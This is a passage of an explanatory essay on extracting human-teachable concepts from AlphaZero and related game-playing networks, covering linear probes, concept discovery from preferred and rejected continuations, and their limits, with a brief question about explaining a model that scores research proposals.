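# Extracting teachable concepts from superhuman game-playing networks, and whether the method could explain a model that judges research

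## What is inside a game-playing network, and what counts as a concept?

Concept extraction is a branch of interpretability, the study of how trained neural networks arrive at their outputs. Researchers search the numbers inside a network for knowledge that a person could learn and use. Experts need this when a machine ranks a chess move, or a proposed research project, above the ones they would have chosen, and they want to know why before deciding whether to follow its recommendation.

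Chess players can already use a program to see how good a move is and what may follow it. They still have to work out for themselves why the move is good and in which other positions the same idea would apply. Much of the evidence on whether researchers can learn more than this from a program comes from AlphaZero, a DeepMind (now Google DeepMind) program that plays chess, Go and shogi (Japanese chess) at a superhuman level.

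Earlier chess programs were easier to inspect than AlphaZero, which has no handwritten list of features for evaluating a position. *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017), the paper that introduced AlphaZero, describes how the 2016 version of Stockfish, then a world-champion program, used a long list written by its programmers. The list included material, king safety, pawn structure and whether a player still has both bishops. Each feature had a weight, and the evaluation was the weighted sum, so a player who doubted the result could see which features had decided it.

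### How AlphaZero chooses a move

AlphaZero consists of a neural network and a look-ahead procedure. The network receives a position as a stack of 119 eight-by-eight grids, matching the squares of the board. Each side has one grid for each type of piece, with a 1 on every square that holds such a piece and a 0 everywhere else. The stack includes these grids for each of the last eight positions of the game. The remaining grids record information such as castling rights and move counts. The input does not indicate which pieces are valuable or which squares are important.

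The input then passes through a chain of 20 layers. McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues (2022), in *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero*, describe these as residual layers: each one keeps the numbers it receives and adds a correction to them. In the notation of the study's 2021 preprint, slightly simplified, layer 5 computes

x₅ = ReLU(x₄ + g₅(x₄)),

where x₄ stands for the numbers that leave layer 4, g₅ is the correction that layer 5 has learned to make, and ReLU replaces every negative result with zero. The correction at a square depends only on that square and its near neighbours, so the influence of a distant rook needs several layers to arrive. Each layer puts out 256 numbers for each of the 64 squares, or 16,384 in all. These are the layer's activations for that position. Looking inside AlphaZero means looking at lists of this kind.

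After the last layer, the network splits into two outputs. The policy is a probability for each possible move. The value is a number that estimates the result of the game, where −1 is a loss, 0 is a draw and 1 is a win.

AlphaZero chooses moves using Monte Carlo tree search, which explores continuations using the network's policy and value outputs, rather than simply playing the move with the highest policy. Each simulation starts from the current position and follows moves through the continuations already examined. At each step the search favours moves with a high policy, moves that led to high values in earlier simulations, and moves it has seldom tried. When it reaches a position that the network has not yet evaluated, the network computes a policy and a value for it, and the search adds that value to the average for each move that led there. During training AlphaZero ran 800 simulations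 for every move. In match play it chooses the move that the simulations visited most often.

The policy makes this search very selective. Silver and colleagues report that AlphaZero examined about 80 thousand chess positions per second, compared with 70 million for Stockfish. Combining a network with search makes AlphaZero's moves harder to explain, because it may play a move that the network rated highest from the start or one that the search moved ahead of the network's first choice. McGrath and colleagues examined the network alone, and note that its top-rated move is not necessarily the one AlphaZero would play.

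### Training without human games

AlphaZero starts with random parameters, the adjustable numbers that fix what each layer computes, and plays against itself. Beyond the rules it has almost no information about the game. Each position from these games supplies two training targets: the proportions π in which the search spread its visits over the available moves, and the final result z. Training adjusts the parameters so as to reduce the quantity

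(z − v)² − Σ π(a) log p(a),

plus a penalty on large parameters. The first term shrinks as the value v approaches the actual result. The second shrinks as the policy p puts its probability on the moves a that the search visited most. Because the network plays better with the search than without it, the policy always has a somewhat stronger player to imitate, and a better policy in turn makes the next round of searches better.

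Silver and colleagues trained the chess version of AlphaZero on 44 million such games in nine hours. It overtook Stockfish after four hours, and the finished program then played 100 games against Stockfish, winning 28 and drawing the rest. They tracked its progress in Elo ratings, which are calculated from players' results so that the gap between two ratings predicts the score between the two players. On the usual scale, a player rated 400 points above an opponent is expected to score about ten points for every one the opponent scores. The same method, with a separate network for each game, also worked for shogi and Go. According to *Learning to Play* (2026), a textbook on reinforcement learning, AlphaZero was the first program to show that a general design could also be a strong one.

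Before AlphaZero, researchers had found recognisable concepts inside image classifiers and language models, but those networks might have contained human concepts only because people had written the text and chosen the image categories used to train them. The networks were also no better than people at their tasks. McGrath and colleagues chose AlphaZero because it learned without human games and plays better than people. If something like a human concept turns up in its activations, it cannot have come from imitating human players, and is most likely there because it helps to predict good moves and results. AlphaZero may also contain useful ideas that nobody has named, since nothing in its training tied it to the vocabulary of human players.

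### Concepts, concept vectors and probes

A small piece of chess knowledge can serve as an example. Each side begins with two bishops, one that moves only on light squares and one that moves only on dark squares. A player who keeps both has the "bishop pair" and can attack squares of either colour, which most players count as a slight advantage. McGrath and colleagues write it as a function of the position s:

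c(s) = 1 if the player to move has both bishops, and 0 otherwise.

They count any function of this sort as a concept, including graded ones such as the difference in the number of pawns or a score for how freely the pieces can move. This definition lets a program label a hundred thousand positions without help, but it covers only concepts that somebody has already thought to write down.

Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, needed a broader definition because they were looking for concepts that no one had written down. They define a concept as "a unit of knowledge", meaning that it helps with some task and leaves out whatever is irrelevant. They make this testable by asking whether one player or network can pass the concept on to another. For example, a person who has learned what a beak is can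 use it to recognise birds. By this standard, a chess pupil has learned a concept when it leads to better moves in positions the pupil has not met before, so being able to count bishops does not show much learning on its own.

The simplest hypothesis about how a list of 16,384 activations could represent the bishop pair is that the concept corresponds to a direction, given by one weight for each activation. A position's score is the sum of its activations, each multiplied by its weight. If the score is high for positions with the bishop pair and low for positions without it, the list of weights is a concept vector for the bishop pair. In a toy layer with three activations, the weights might be (0, 2, −1). A position with activations (0.4, 1.5, 0.2) then scores 2.8, and one with activations (0.9, 0.1, 0.6) scores −0.4. If the first position has the bishop pair and the second does not, and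 the same pattern holds over thousands of other positions, the vector is a good candidate. A vector can be an equally good candidate when chess players have no term for what it tracks.

Schut and colleagues call this assumption of linearity a strong one. They adopt it because it has worked in many kinds of network, but a method that looks only for directions will miss any concept that a network encodes nonlinearly.

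For a concept that people can already label, researchers usually find the vector by training a linear probe. They run a large set of positions through the network, record the activations x at one layer, and have a program compute c(s) for each position. They then fit weights w and a constant b so that

σ(w·x + b)

comes as close as possible to c(s), where w·x is the weighted sum just described and σ squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. The network itself stays as it was; only the probe learns. A penalty pushes most of the weights towards zero, since a probe with 16,384 free weights could otherwise memorise its examples, and the researchers score the result on positions that they held back.

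A high score means that a simple sum can recover the concept from that layer. The network may not use the information when it chooses a move, and it may not have computed it either. All of a layer's information about the position was already in the input, and the layer can only make it easier to extract. For example, two bishops nearly always stand on opposite colours, so a probe could detect the bishop pair very well by adding up the bishops in the input grid, before the network has computed anything. McGrath and colleagues therefore run the same probes on the raw input and on an untrained network, and look for improvement over both. Many human concepts pass that comparison, some much more convincingly than others.

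### What only the machine knows

Probes of this kind can find only concepts that people can already name. Schut and colleagues illustrate this limit with two overlapping circles, one for what humans know (H) and one for what machines know (M). "Know" here covers both concepts and the abilities that depend on them.

The overlap contains what humans and machines share, and the bishop pair belongs there if AlphaZero has it. The human side outside the overlap contains what only humans know, plausibly including the craft of playing against other people. The 2023 preprint of the study describes how a human player may complicate a drawn position in the hope that the opponent makes a mistake, or simplify a winning one to save time and energy. AlphaZero trained only against itself, and its training gave no reward for a quick win. The machine side outside the overlap, M − H, contains what only machines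 know. Schut and colleagues argue that most interpretability research has neglected this region by trying to fit whatever a machine has learned into the overlap.

In M − H, they hope to find knowledge that people lack, or new ways of reasoning with knowledge that people have. A program can also beat people merely by examining more positions than they can, but no lesson would pass that ability on, so it does not count as knowledge here.

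Their example of M − H comes from Go. In March 2016 AlphaGo, the forerunner of AlphaZero, played a match in Seoul against Lee Sedol, the winner of 18 world titles. Demis Hassabis, a co-founder of DeepMind and an author of both AlphaZero studies, recalls in *From games to biology and beyond* (2026) that AlphaGo's 37th move in the second game was so unconventional that professional commentators at first took it for a mistake, but that about a hundred moves later the stone was exactly where AlphaGo needed it to win. In its account of the match, Google put the chance of a human playing the move at 1 in 10,000. Lee had thought of AlphaGo as a machine that calculated probabilities, but he changed his mind, and Google DeepMind's *AlphaGo* page quotes him as saying, "Surely, AlphaGo is creative."

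Move 37 is a good illustration, but it proves less than its fame suggests. The figure of 1 in 10,000 measures how unusual the move was, not how good it was. Google gives the same figure for move 78 of the fourth game, which Lee found himself and which led to his only win, so humans can find such improbable moves too. Humans also influenced AlphaGo, which learned from expert games before it played against itself. Most importantly, a single move is not a concept in Schut and colleagues' sense. Players could study move 37 for years without being able to tell in which other positions the idea behind it would work. Finding out would require identifying the idea, collecting other positions that call for it, and checking whether players who study those positions improve.

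A research-value model, which is trained to predict how valuable proposed research will turn out to be, could pose the same problem outside games. It would score each proposal, and whatever produced the score would lie in its activations, as in AlphaZero. Training on outcomes rewards accurate predictions, whether or not the model reaches them for the reasons scientists would give. The model might therefore favour a project for reasons that its overseers have no name for, or would reject if they could see them. Overseers are the people responsible for approving, questioning or redirecting what an AI system proposes. Schut and colleagues suggest that their methods could form a framework for finding concepts in other systems, but they tried them only on AlphaZero.

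## Did AlphaZero learn the concepts that human players use?

To test whether AlphaZero learned human chess concepts, McGrath and colleagues took about 200 of them and trained a separate probe for each one at every layer of the network and at successive stages of its training.

Stockfish 8, the 2016 version, supplied 93 of the concepts. They are variants of 13 terms in its handwritten evaluation, such as material, mobility, king safety, threats and the total score, computed for each player and for different phases of the game. Later versions are stronger but harder to use for this purpose. As *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (2025) explains, a small neural network became the main evaluation in version 12, released in 2020, displacing terms that chess players can read. Using Stockfish 8 also let the researchers compare their observations with those in Matthew Sadler and Natasha Regan's book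 *Game Changer*, which had examined the same version alongside AlphaZero.

McGrath and colleagues wrote the other 116 concepts themselves, and most of these are narrower. One is true when a knight attacks two more valuable pieces at once (a fork). Another is true when a piece is pinned, meaning it cannot move without exposing its own king. A third is true when the opponent could checkmate immediately if it were their turn. Many of the rest describe pawns.

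The positions came from 100,000 games drawn at random from ChessBase, a large archive of human games. After removing duplicates, the researchers used up to 100,000 positions to train each probe, 30,000 to tune it and another 30,000 to test it. For yes-or-no concepts, they balanced the sets so that half the positions had the concept. They probed every stage of AlphaZero's training with the same positions, so a change in a probe's score could come only from a change in the network.

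### Training and scoring a probe

Each probe g is a weighted sum of the activations x, as described earlier. Training chooses the weights w that minimise

average of (g(x) − c(s))² + λ Σ|wᵢ|.

The first part is the probe's error in estimating the concept c(s), and λ sets the strength of the penalty on the weights. For a graded concept such as mobility, the probe leaves out the function σ.

McGrath and colleagues scored the graded concepts with the coefficient of determination,

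r² = 1 − Σ(c − g)² / Σ(c − c̄)²,

where c̄ is the concept's average over the test positions. A probe that always guessed the average would score 0, and a perfect one would score 1. For yes-or-no concepts the score is twice the accuracy minus one, so guessing scores 0 and a probe that is right nine times out of ten scores 0.8.

The researchers plotted each concept's scores on a grid, with the network's layers along one axis and its training steps along the other. They call this a what–when–where plot. Each training step adjusts the network's parameters using a batch of 4,096 positions, and this version of AlphaZero trained for a million steps. Reading across the layers at a fixed step shows where in the network the concept becomes readable, and reading across the steps at a fixed layer shows when AlphaZero acquired it.

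The raw input (layer 0) and the untrained network (step 0) form two edges of the grid, so each plot contains both baselines. As a further check, the researchers trained probes to predict random numbers instead of concepts. Those probes scored zero everywhere, so the method does not find patterns in arbitrary labels.

### What the probes found

Many of the plots have the same shape. Scores stay low in every layer until about 32,000 steps, or 3% of the way through training. After that, they start low, climb steeply over the first layers, and level off after about the tenth of the 20. Even the plot for Stockfish's total score, which combines all its other terms, has this shape. McGrath and colleagues report an r² above 0.75 for it after ten layers, from 64,000 steps onwards. A second training run, from different random parameters, gave similar plots.

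The results for some concepts are weak evidence either way. A probe can count each side's pieces from the raw input, so its success doesn't show that AlphaZero learned to count them. The number of pawns on the same colour of square as a player's bishop is hard to predict from any layer, and a few concepts score close to zero throughout. Most of the poor scores involve pawns, possibly because the penalty limits a probe to a few activations. There are usually more pawns than other pieces, so the probe may miss some of them.

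Unlike the scores for most concepts, the score for the threat of checkmate in one move keeps rising through all 20 layers. Recognising this threat requires working out what the opponent could do next. The probes detect it from the network alone, without the tree search, so the network itself does some looking ahead.

The probes' mistakes support the same conclusion. McGrath and colleagues examined the 0.05% of test positions where the probe for Stockfish's total score was furthest off. In 12 of these positions the probe's estimate was better for White than Stockfish's, and in all 12 White could capture Black's queen. The researchers suggest that this is because the two programs search differently. Stockfish searches deeper while pieces are being exchanged, so its evaluation function can ignore a capture that is about to happen. AlphaZero's search may stop halfway through an exchange, so its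 network has to judge positions with a capture still pending. If they are right, the probe got Stockfish's score wrong because it had picked up the pending capture, which Stockfish's evaluation leaves to its search. This was the first combination of concept, layer and training stage they checked for such errors, so the example is less likely to be a lucky selection.

A few concepts become harder to read as AlphaZero improves. In well-trained networks, the scores for threats and for imbalance (a term that rewards certain combinations of pieces, such as the bishop pair) peak at an early layer and then drop sharply. Stockfish's material score, which adjusts the value of each piece to the phase of the game, does the same after about 100,000 training steps. The drop fits Sadler and Regan's earlier observation that AlphaZero treats material differently from Stockfish 8. It could also occur because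 later layers use the information and then discard it, or because they keep it in a form that a weighted sum cannot recover.

Pálsson and Björnsson demonstrate the last possibility in *Empirical Evaluation of Concept Probing for Game-Playing Agents* (2024). They trained a network to compress a chess position into 32 numbers and then rebuild the position from them. As training went on, a linear probe on the 32 numbers became worse at detecting whether White had a queen, even though the network could rebuild the position almost perfectly. A small neural network used as a probe more accurately reflected what the 32 numbers encoded. A falling score on a linear probe is therefore weak evidence that a network has lost a concept.

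### Human concepts and AlphaZero's evaluation

To find out whether these concepts have any bearing on what the network puts out, McGrath and colleagues tried to predict AlphaZero's value v from human concepts alone, with the formula

v ≈ tanh(w·c(s) + b),

where c(s) is now a list of several concepts and tanh keeps the result between −1 and 1. They fitted the weights afresh at each stage of training.

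When the list contained only the differences in the number of pawns, knights, bishops, rooks and queens, the weights settled near the values beginners learn by about 128,000 training steps. Those values are three pawns for a knight or bishop, five for a rook and nine for a queen.

The researchers then used six of Stockfish's broader terms. Material and space (the number of safe squares near the centre) began to gain weight after 2,000 steps. King safety, threats and mobility had no detectable weight until after 8,000 steps, and their weights grew substantially only from 32,000 steps, when many concepts also became readable in the activations. Imbalance never gained much weight. A probe can find it in the early layers but not in the last one, so AlphaZero seems to compute something like it without using it directly in the value.

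These weights describe a formula that imitates AlphaZero's value, but the network may compute that value differently. Such a formula can also leave much of a network's evaluation unexplained. Pálsson and Björnsson (2023), in *Unveiling Concepts Learned by a World-Class Chess-Playing Agent*, tested this on the neural network that replaced Stockfish's handwritten evaluation. On 100,000 positions, the best weighted sum of the old handwritten terms accounted for less than half of the variation in the network's evaluations.

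King safety accounted for much of the disagreement. Pálsson and Björnsson estimated how much each term contributed to r² by averaging over all the combinations of terms in which it could appear. King safety contributed 0.086 for the handwritten evaluation, but only 0.019 for the network. In positions where the two evaluations favoured opposite sides, the handwritten one often exaggerated the danger from a rook or queen that could attack the king immediately, while the network's evaluation was more realistic. They concluded that the network does take account of king safety, but measures it differently and more effectively.

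McGrath and colleagues predicted a human evaluation from AlphaZero's activations, and their r² of 0.75 means that the activations contain most of the information in that evaluation. Pálsson and Björnsson ran the regression in the opposite direction, predicting a machine's evaluation from human terms. Their low score means that those terms, added together, leave most of the machine's judgement unexplained. Both results can be true of the same network. Explaining why a machine prefers one option to another requires the second kind of result, which successful probes don't provide, however many there are.

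### Openings and the order of learning

McGrath and colleagues also asked whether AlphaZero had learned chess in the same order as people did. They compared AlphaZero's policy for White's first move with human games going back to the fifteenth century, and measured the spread of choices in bits. The spread ranges from zero, if a player always chooses the same move, to log₂ 20, or 4.32 bits, if all 20 possible first moves are equally likely.

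The spread of AlphaZero's first moves began at 4.32 bits and narrowed to an average of 2.86. In recorded human games, the spread grew from only 0.33 bits before 1800, when nearly everyone advanced the king's pawn two squares, to 1.87 by the end of the twentieth century. The comparison is loose because AlphaZero's record starts with random play, while the human archive contains few beginners. The noise added to AlphaZero's training games also kept some probability on every move.

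AlphaZero first learned roughly what the pieces are worth, then quickly adopted standard openings between about 25,000 and 60,000 training steps. Over that period, the total probability its policy gave to the four most familiar replies to the king's pawn opening rose from 20% to 80%.

The opening AlphaZero came to prefer could depend on chance. In the Ruy Lopez, Black has two main third moves that experts now consider equally good. Of four training runs, two put 86% and 89% of their move probability on the pawn move 3...a6, and the other two put 89% and 93% on the knight move 3...Nf6, known as the Berlin defence. Nenad Tomašev, one of the researchers, told Doggers in *How AlphaZero Learns Chess* that being able to retrain AlphaZero many times made it a "Petri dish" for asking whether chess theory has a natural order of development. The runs partly agreed, but the Ruy Lopez results show that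 even a very strong preference in a network may reflect the history of one training run rather than a reason in the game.

Vladimir Kramnik, a former world champion and a co-author of the study, examined the order of learning by reading games between versions of AlphaZero from different stages of training. He did this before seeing the other results. The version from 32,000 steps beat the one from 16,000 in all 100 of their games, and Kramnik thought the weaker version had only a crude grasp of material. The version from 64,000 steps won 79 games against the 32,000-step version, drew 20 and lost one. Kramnik thought the main difference between these two was in king safety, especially in judging attacks that involve a long-term sacrifice. By 128,000 steps, AlphaZero was much better at telling which attacks would succeed.

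This is one expert's reading, but it matches the order in which the weights for material and king safety grew. Kramnik also had the impression that AlphaZero learned tactics, the short forcing sequences that win material, before slower positional play. A follow-up test supported this only slightly. Between 32,000 and 64,000 training steps, AlphaZero gained 365 Elo points in games from tactical openings and 343 in games from positional ones, a difference that McGrath and colleagues call circumstantial evidence.

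### Hex and Go

Researchers studying other games at about the same time found much the same thing, and could check some points that the chess study had left open. *Evaluation Beyond Task Performance* (Lovering, Forde and colleagues, 2022) studied an AlphaZero-style program for Hex, in which two players fill cells on a board and each tries to build a chain between two opposite sides. Hex players learn useful patterns such as the "bridge", in which two pieces have two empty cells between them and filling either cell would connect them. If the opponent fills one, the player fills the other.

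Lovering and colleagues probed for nine such patterns on boards they generated. As a control, they rearranged the cells of every board in the same way, which kept all the information but destroyed the patterns. They then counted only how much more accurate the probes were on the original boards than on the rearranged ones. They also ran behavioural tests, using positions that the program would win if it played the pattern correctly and lose otherwise. By the end of training, the program could use all the patterns that help a player to connect, and the probes could detect them.

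The program did worse with "dead" cells, which cannot affect the result whoever fills them. Human players learn not to waste a move there, but the fully trained program still played there in 25% of the tests, and the concept was harder to read with probes. This is probably because training rewards only the result, and a wasted move doesn't change the result of a game that is already won or lost. A very strong program may therefore lack a concept that people find useful because it doesn't need it.

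Results on the behavioural tests also improved before the probe results did. Lovering and colleagues infer that the tree search finds a pattern first and the network learns it later by imitating the search. They did not alter the network's activations to see whether its play changed, so their evidence that the network uses the information the probes detect is correlational.

In the trained Hex program, patterns that win at once were easiest to read in the final layers, and patterns whose benefit comes later were easiest to read in the middle layers. The layer where a concept is found may not be fixed. *Increasing Skill Level Recruits Deeper Attention Layers in a Frozen Chess Transformer* (Litman, 2026) studied Maia-3, a chess network that imitates human players at whatever Elo rating the user selects. Raising the rating from 700 to 2500 moved the computation behind forks between half a layer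 and nearly a whole layer deeper in the eight-layer network, although its parameters stayed the same.

For *Understanding Game-Playing Agents with Natural Language Annotations*, Tomlin, He and Klein (2022) collected about 10,000 Go games on which volunteer teachers had commented move by move. They trained probes to predict from a network's activations whether the comment on a position would contain a given Go term. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, the probes scored 0.91 for "pincer" (an attack on a stone that approaches a corner), about 0.7 for "wall", and about 0.65 for "cut" (a move that separates two groups of stones). They scored higher, averaging 0.96 or more, for patterns that a program could detect on the board, and could predict these patterns from earlier layers than the terms from the comments.

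Tomlin and colleagues compared two networks, one trained to imitate human moves and one that had learned through self-play. The same terms were easy to read in both, with a correlation of 0.97. That supports the view that networks can arrive at human concepts without human games. However, "opponents", a control word that is not a Go term, scored 0.85 in one network and 0.89 in the other, higher than nearly all the real Go terms. Presumably teachers use the word in certain kinds of position, and the probes detected those positions. A probe for a real concept can also succeed by detecting something that usually accompanies it.

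### What a high score is worth

Pálsson and Björnsson's 2024 study most directly tests whether a high probe score means that a concept matters. They trained six new versions of Stockfish's network, each time removing every position with a particular concept from the training data. Each version then played 9,000 games against a network trained on all the data, and its loss in Elo measured the concept's importance. The network trained without positions in which only one side had a queen lost 31.6 points. Removing a concept that the researchers had made up to be useless, having exactly five pawns on dark squares, led to a loss of 1.8 points, too small to distinguish from zero.

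Linear probe scores on the normal network had a correlation of 0.69 with these losses. Pálsson and Björnsson call that moderate, and with only six concepts it could easily be chance. The scores can also be misleading. Probes could tell almost equally well whether only one side had a pair of bishops and whether only one side had a pair of knights, but the bishop pair was worth 21.7 points and the knight pair 10.

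For the less important concepts, the probes did about as well on a network trained without the concept as on the normal one. The network could hardly have learned the concept from positions it never saw, so the probe must have been assembling it from other information. The drop in a probe's score after such retraining was a much better guide to importance, with a correlation of 0.83 for linear probes and 0.92 for small neural-network probes. But measuring this drop requires training a new network for every concept, which is rarely practical for a large model.

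Subtracting the score on an untrained network, one of the baselines in the AlphaZero study, did not help. With the subtraction, the correlation for linear probes was 0.64. This baseline may be more informative in a deep network like AlphaZero's, where concepts emerge over many layers, than in Stockfish's much shallower one.

A score also depends on the positions used to obtain it. McGrath and colleagues took theirs from human games, which may differ from the positions AlphaZero reaches when it plays itself, and the Hex boards contained randomly placed pieces. Balancing the examples also matters. Suppose a probe is right 90% of the time both when a concept is present and when it is absent. On a balanced test, where half the positions contain the concept, it scores 0.8. But if the concept occurs in only one in a hundred positions in ordinary play, about 11 of every 12 positions the probe flags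 there will be false alarms.

McGrath and colleagues acknowledge that no value of r² establishes that a network has a concept, and that a probe cannot distinguish a concept from something that reliably accompanies it. Changing the activations and observing how the network's choices change is a stronger test, though it can push the network into states that never arise in play.

### What the probes left unexplained

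In most of the plots, the scores stop rising about halfway through the network. The later layers may be choosing a move or computing things that were not among the 200 or so concepts. To study the activations without a list of concepts, McGrath and colleagues used non-negative matrix factorisation. For each layer, this method finds a small set of recurring patterns, called factors, whose weighted sums approximate the activations at every square. They extracted 36 factors from each of the 20 layers, 720 in all.

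Some of the factors in the early layers made sense. One in the third layer appears to count how many of the opponent's pieces can move to each square. Others show a player's available diagonal moves, up to three squares long in the first layer and extending across the board in later ones. Most factors in the later layers remained unexplained. Kramnik told Doggers that AlphaZero seemed to find meaning in certain patterns that make little sense to people. Because it plays so well, he suspected that the patterns do make sense and that human players have been missing them.

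## How can a concept that people have no name for be found?

The unexplained factors in McGrath and colleagues' study recur in AlphaZero's activations, but a pattern can recur without affecting which move AlphaZero chooses. Schut and colleagues started from the choice, comparing a continuation that AlphaZero preferred with one it rejected and looking for a direction in the activations that separates the two. AlphaZero's preference replaces the human label, so nobody has to name the concept beforehand.

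Directions that separate two continuations are easy to find, but most are useless. The method therefore generates many candidates and keeps only those that pass two filters. A weaker network must be able to learn from positions that exemplify the candidate, and the candidate must fit AlphaZero's games better than human games. About 17 in every 1,000 candidates pass both filters.

### Positions that divide two versions of AlphaZero

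Schut and colleagues wanted ideas that AlphaZero learned late in training, since these are more likely to be complex and perhaps new. They took two versions of AlphaZero that differed by 75 Elo points and kept the positions from AlphaZero's games in which the two versions ranked different moves first. They found 3,974 such positions, according to their 2023 preprint.

A gap of 75 rating points is small. On the usual scale, the stronger player would score about 61 out of 100, although a footnote in the preprint gives 68. Two versions this close should agree on basic matters such as the value of a queen.

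Some of their disagreements may still be accidents of training, like the preferences of separate training runs for different replies to the Ruy Lopez. The next step removes some of these cases because it uses only continuations that the tree search ranked as clearly better or worse than one another.

### Preferred and rejected continuations

For each position, the researchers run AlphaZero's tree search and take the continuation (a sequence of positions, with moves by both sides) that ends in the position AlphaZero rates most favourable. They also take a second continuation from the same search, with a lower value or fewer visits. The continuations in the preprint are 5 or 10 positions long.

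Comparing sequences can reveal dynamic concepts, which appear only as a game unfolds. A static concept, such as the bishop pair, is visible in a single position. Schut's doctoral thesis, *How Machine Learning Models Encode Knowledge* (2025), which includes the AlphaZero work, uses the example of a car, where being on a motorway is static and accelerating is dynamic.

AlphaZero may choose a continuation because it increases something, such as the activity of its pieces, which Schut and colleagues call active planning. Or it may choose one that keeps something from increasing, as when a plan avoids the loss of a piece. They call this prophylactic planning, after the chess term for preventive moves. If the two continuations are about equally good, the choice is arbitrary and there is no concept to find, so the researchers ignore pairs with similar values and visit counts. The preprint's thresholds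 are a gap of 0.20 in value, 10% of the visits, or both.

### Finding the vector

Let z⁺ₜ be a layer's activations for the position t steps into the preferred continuation, and z⁻ₜ the activations at the same depth of the rejected one. For an active plan, Schut and colleagues look for the vector v that minimises

Σ|vᵢ|

subject to

v·z⁺ₜ ≥ v·z⁻ₜ for every step t up to T.

The condition requires the preferred continuation to score at least as high as the rejected one at every step. Many vectors can satisfy it. Minimising the sum of the weights' sizes favours a sparse vector, in which most weights are exactly zero, and this helps keep irrelevant information out of the concept. If a concept seems to matter only for the player choosing the plan, the condition applies only at every second step.

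For a preventive plan, the inequality is reversed. As the two problems are printed, reversing the sign of every weight turns a solution of the active problem into a solution of the preventive one, and the sum of the weights' absolute values stays the same. The calculation therefore finds the same direction for both, apart from its sign, and a person has to look at the positions to tell whether AlphaZero was pursuing something or avoiding it.

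Many vectors can satisfy the inequalities from a single pair of continuations, so Schut and colleagues add rejected continuations that branch off later. One might follow AlphaZero's preferred moves for two steps and then depart from them. Each branch adds more inequalities. With continuations of 10 positions, the branches start at up to five different depths. The extra comparisons should remove some noise and make the vector less likely to respond to several unrelated things.

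### A small example

Suppose a layer has only three activations, and a continuation has three steps. Subtracting the rejected continuation's activations from the preferred one's gives these differences:

- step 1: (2, 1, 0)
- step 2: (1, 0, 1)
- step 3: (1, −1, 0)

Suppose also that v must give each difference a score of at least 1. The vector (2, 1, −1) meets this requirement, with scores of 5, 1 and 1, and the absolute values of its weights sum to 4. The vector (1, 0, 0) also meets it, with scores of 2, 1 and 1, but for this vector that sum is 1.

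No other vector does as well. Step 3 requires v₁ − v₂ to be at least 1, so the sizes of the first two weights must add up to at least 1. For the total to be exactly 1, the third weight must be zero, and step 2 then requires v₁ to be at least 1. The answer is therefore (1, 0, 0), so the first activation alone separates the two continuations at every step.

The example adds the "at least 1" requirement to the published formula and would fail without it. If the preferred continuation only has to score at least as high as the rejected one, the vector (0, 0, 0) qualifies, because it gives every position a score of zero. Its weights also have the smallest possible total, so a solver given the published formula could return this vector every time.

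The calculation therefore needs a margin, such as the 1 used here, or another rule that fixes the length of the vector. The size of the margin does not matter, since doubling it only doubles the weights. Schut and colleagues give the constraints without a margin or normalisation in the preprint and its appendix, the journal article and Schut's thesis chapter. They name CVXPY, a standard software package, as their solver in the preprint's appendix. They must have used some further condition to get vectors other than zero, and anyone repeating the work would have to choose one.

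### From one position to many

Finding a vector this way is weak evidence of a concept. At layer 19, the last in AlphaZero's main chain, the solver can adjust 16,384 weights, but the continuations from one starting position supply at most a few dozen inequalities, so a solution will nearly always exist. It may reflect only an incidental difference, such as a pawn standing on a different square in the two continuations.

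Schut and colleagues test whether the same vector separates preferred from rejected continuations in other positions. They run the tree search on these positions and keep those in which the vector scores AlphaZero's continuation at least as high as the rejected one at every step. The positions they keep, together with AlphaZero's continuations, are the concept's prototypes.

In one prototype from the article, White's queen and rooks are well placed to attack a weakened king. Most players would continue the attack on that side of the board by capturing on h5 with a rook. AlphaZero instead retreats its queen to c1 and regroups its pieces on the other side of the board, which is the only way to keep White's advantage. Schut and colleagues describe the concept roughly as manoeuvring pieces across the whole board, and warn that any such label oversimplifies it.

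Passing the test at every step is demanding, but less so than if the steps were independent. If each of ten steps were an independent coin toss, a meaningless vector would pass in about one of 1,024 positions. But successive positions in a game resemble each other, so a vector that passes at one step is likely to pass at the next. The printed condition also accepts ties. A sparse vector uses only a few activations, and ReLU sets many activations to exactly zero. If all the activations the vector uses are zero in both continuations, the position counts as a prototype even though the vector doesn't distinguish between the two.

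### Tests on concepts with known answers

Before searching for unnamed concepts, Schut and colleagues tested the method on concepts that people had already labelled. For a static concept, they fitted a vector on some of the positions, requiring every position with the concept to score at least as high as every position without it. They then measured how often this condition held on the remaining positions.

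The labelled concepts ranged from simple ones, such as whether a particular piece is on the board, to the terms of Stockfish's handwritten evaluation. The researchers also tested the version of the method that compares sequences, using openings and the Strategic Test Suite, a collection of positions grouped by strategic theme. They concluded that it finds good concept vectors from relatively few examples.

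The preprint's detailed results are more uneven. For some of the Stockfish concepts, Schut and colleagues report scores of only about 0 to 0.3, where 1 would mean that the condition always held on new positions. So even when a concept is genuine, the method can produce a vector that fails to generalise. The researchers can see this at once if the concept is labelled, but for an unnamed concept they have no labels and must rely on the filters described below.

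These tests also don't show how well the method works when nobody has grouped the positions. The Strategic Test Suite contains positions that a person has already grouped by theme, but in AlphaZero's games the algorithm has to find a theme and the positions that belong to it at the same time.

### One direction for each plan

The method assumes that a concept corresponds to a single direction and that one concept is enough to explain a plan. Schut and colleagues acknowledge that both assumptions are limitations. A strong plan may improve a knight, restrain a pawn and prepare an exchange at once. A single vector could then mix the three, or capture only the one that is easiest to read from the activations.

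Schut's thesis shows how such mixing can mislead. Its experiments used artificial images of coloured and patterned shapes, and red triangles were more common in some datasets than in others. When red and triangles occurred together more often, their concept vectors were more similar. A standard measure of a concept's influence then gave redness a higher score for the class "striped triangles", although colour does not define that class. In chess, two ideas that usually occur in the same plans could be mixed in the same way.

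A related problem is that a concept vector can depend on where the concept appears in the examples, as Schut found with stripes in images. AlphaZero's layer 19 has separate activations for each square, and a sparse vector uses few of them. The vector may therefore detect an idea on one wing of the board but miss it on the other, though a chess teacher would normally treat both as one concept.

Poupart (2024), in *Contrastive Sparse Autoencoders for Interpreting Planning of Chess-Playing Agents*, tried to let a plan contain several concepts. The study examined Leela Chess Zero, an open-source program modelled on AlphaZero. It used a sparse autoencoder, a second network that represents activations as a few active features from a large dictionary. Poupart divided the dictionary into two parts. Training encouraged one part to hold features shared by the preferred and rejected continuations, and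 the other to hold features active in only one.

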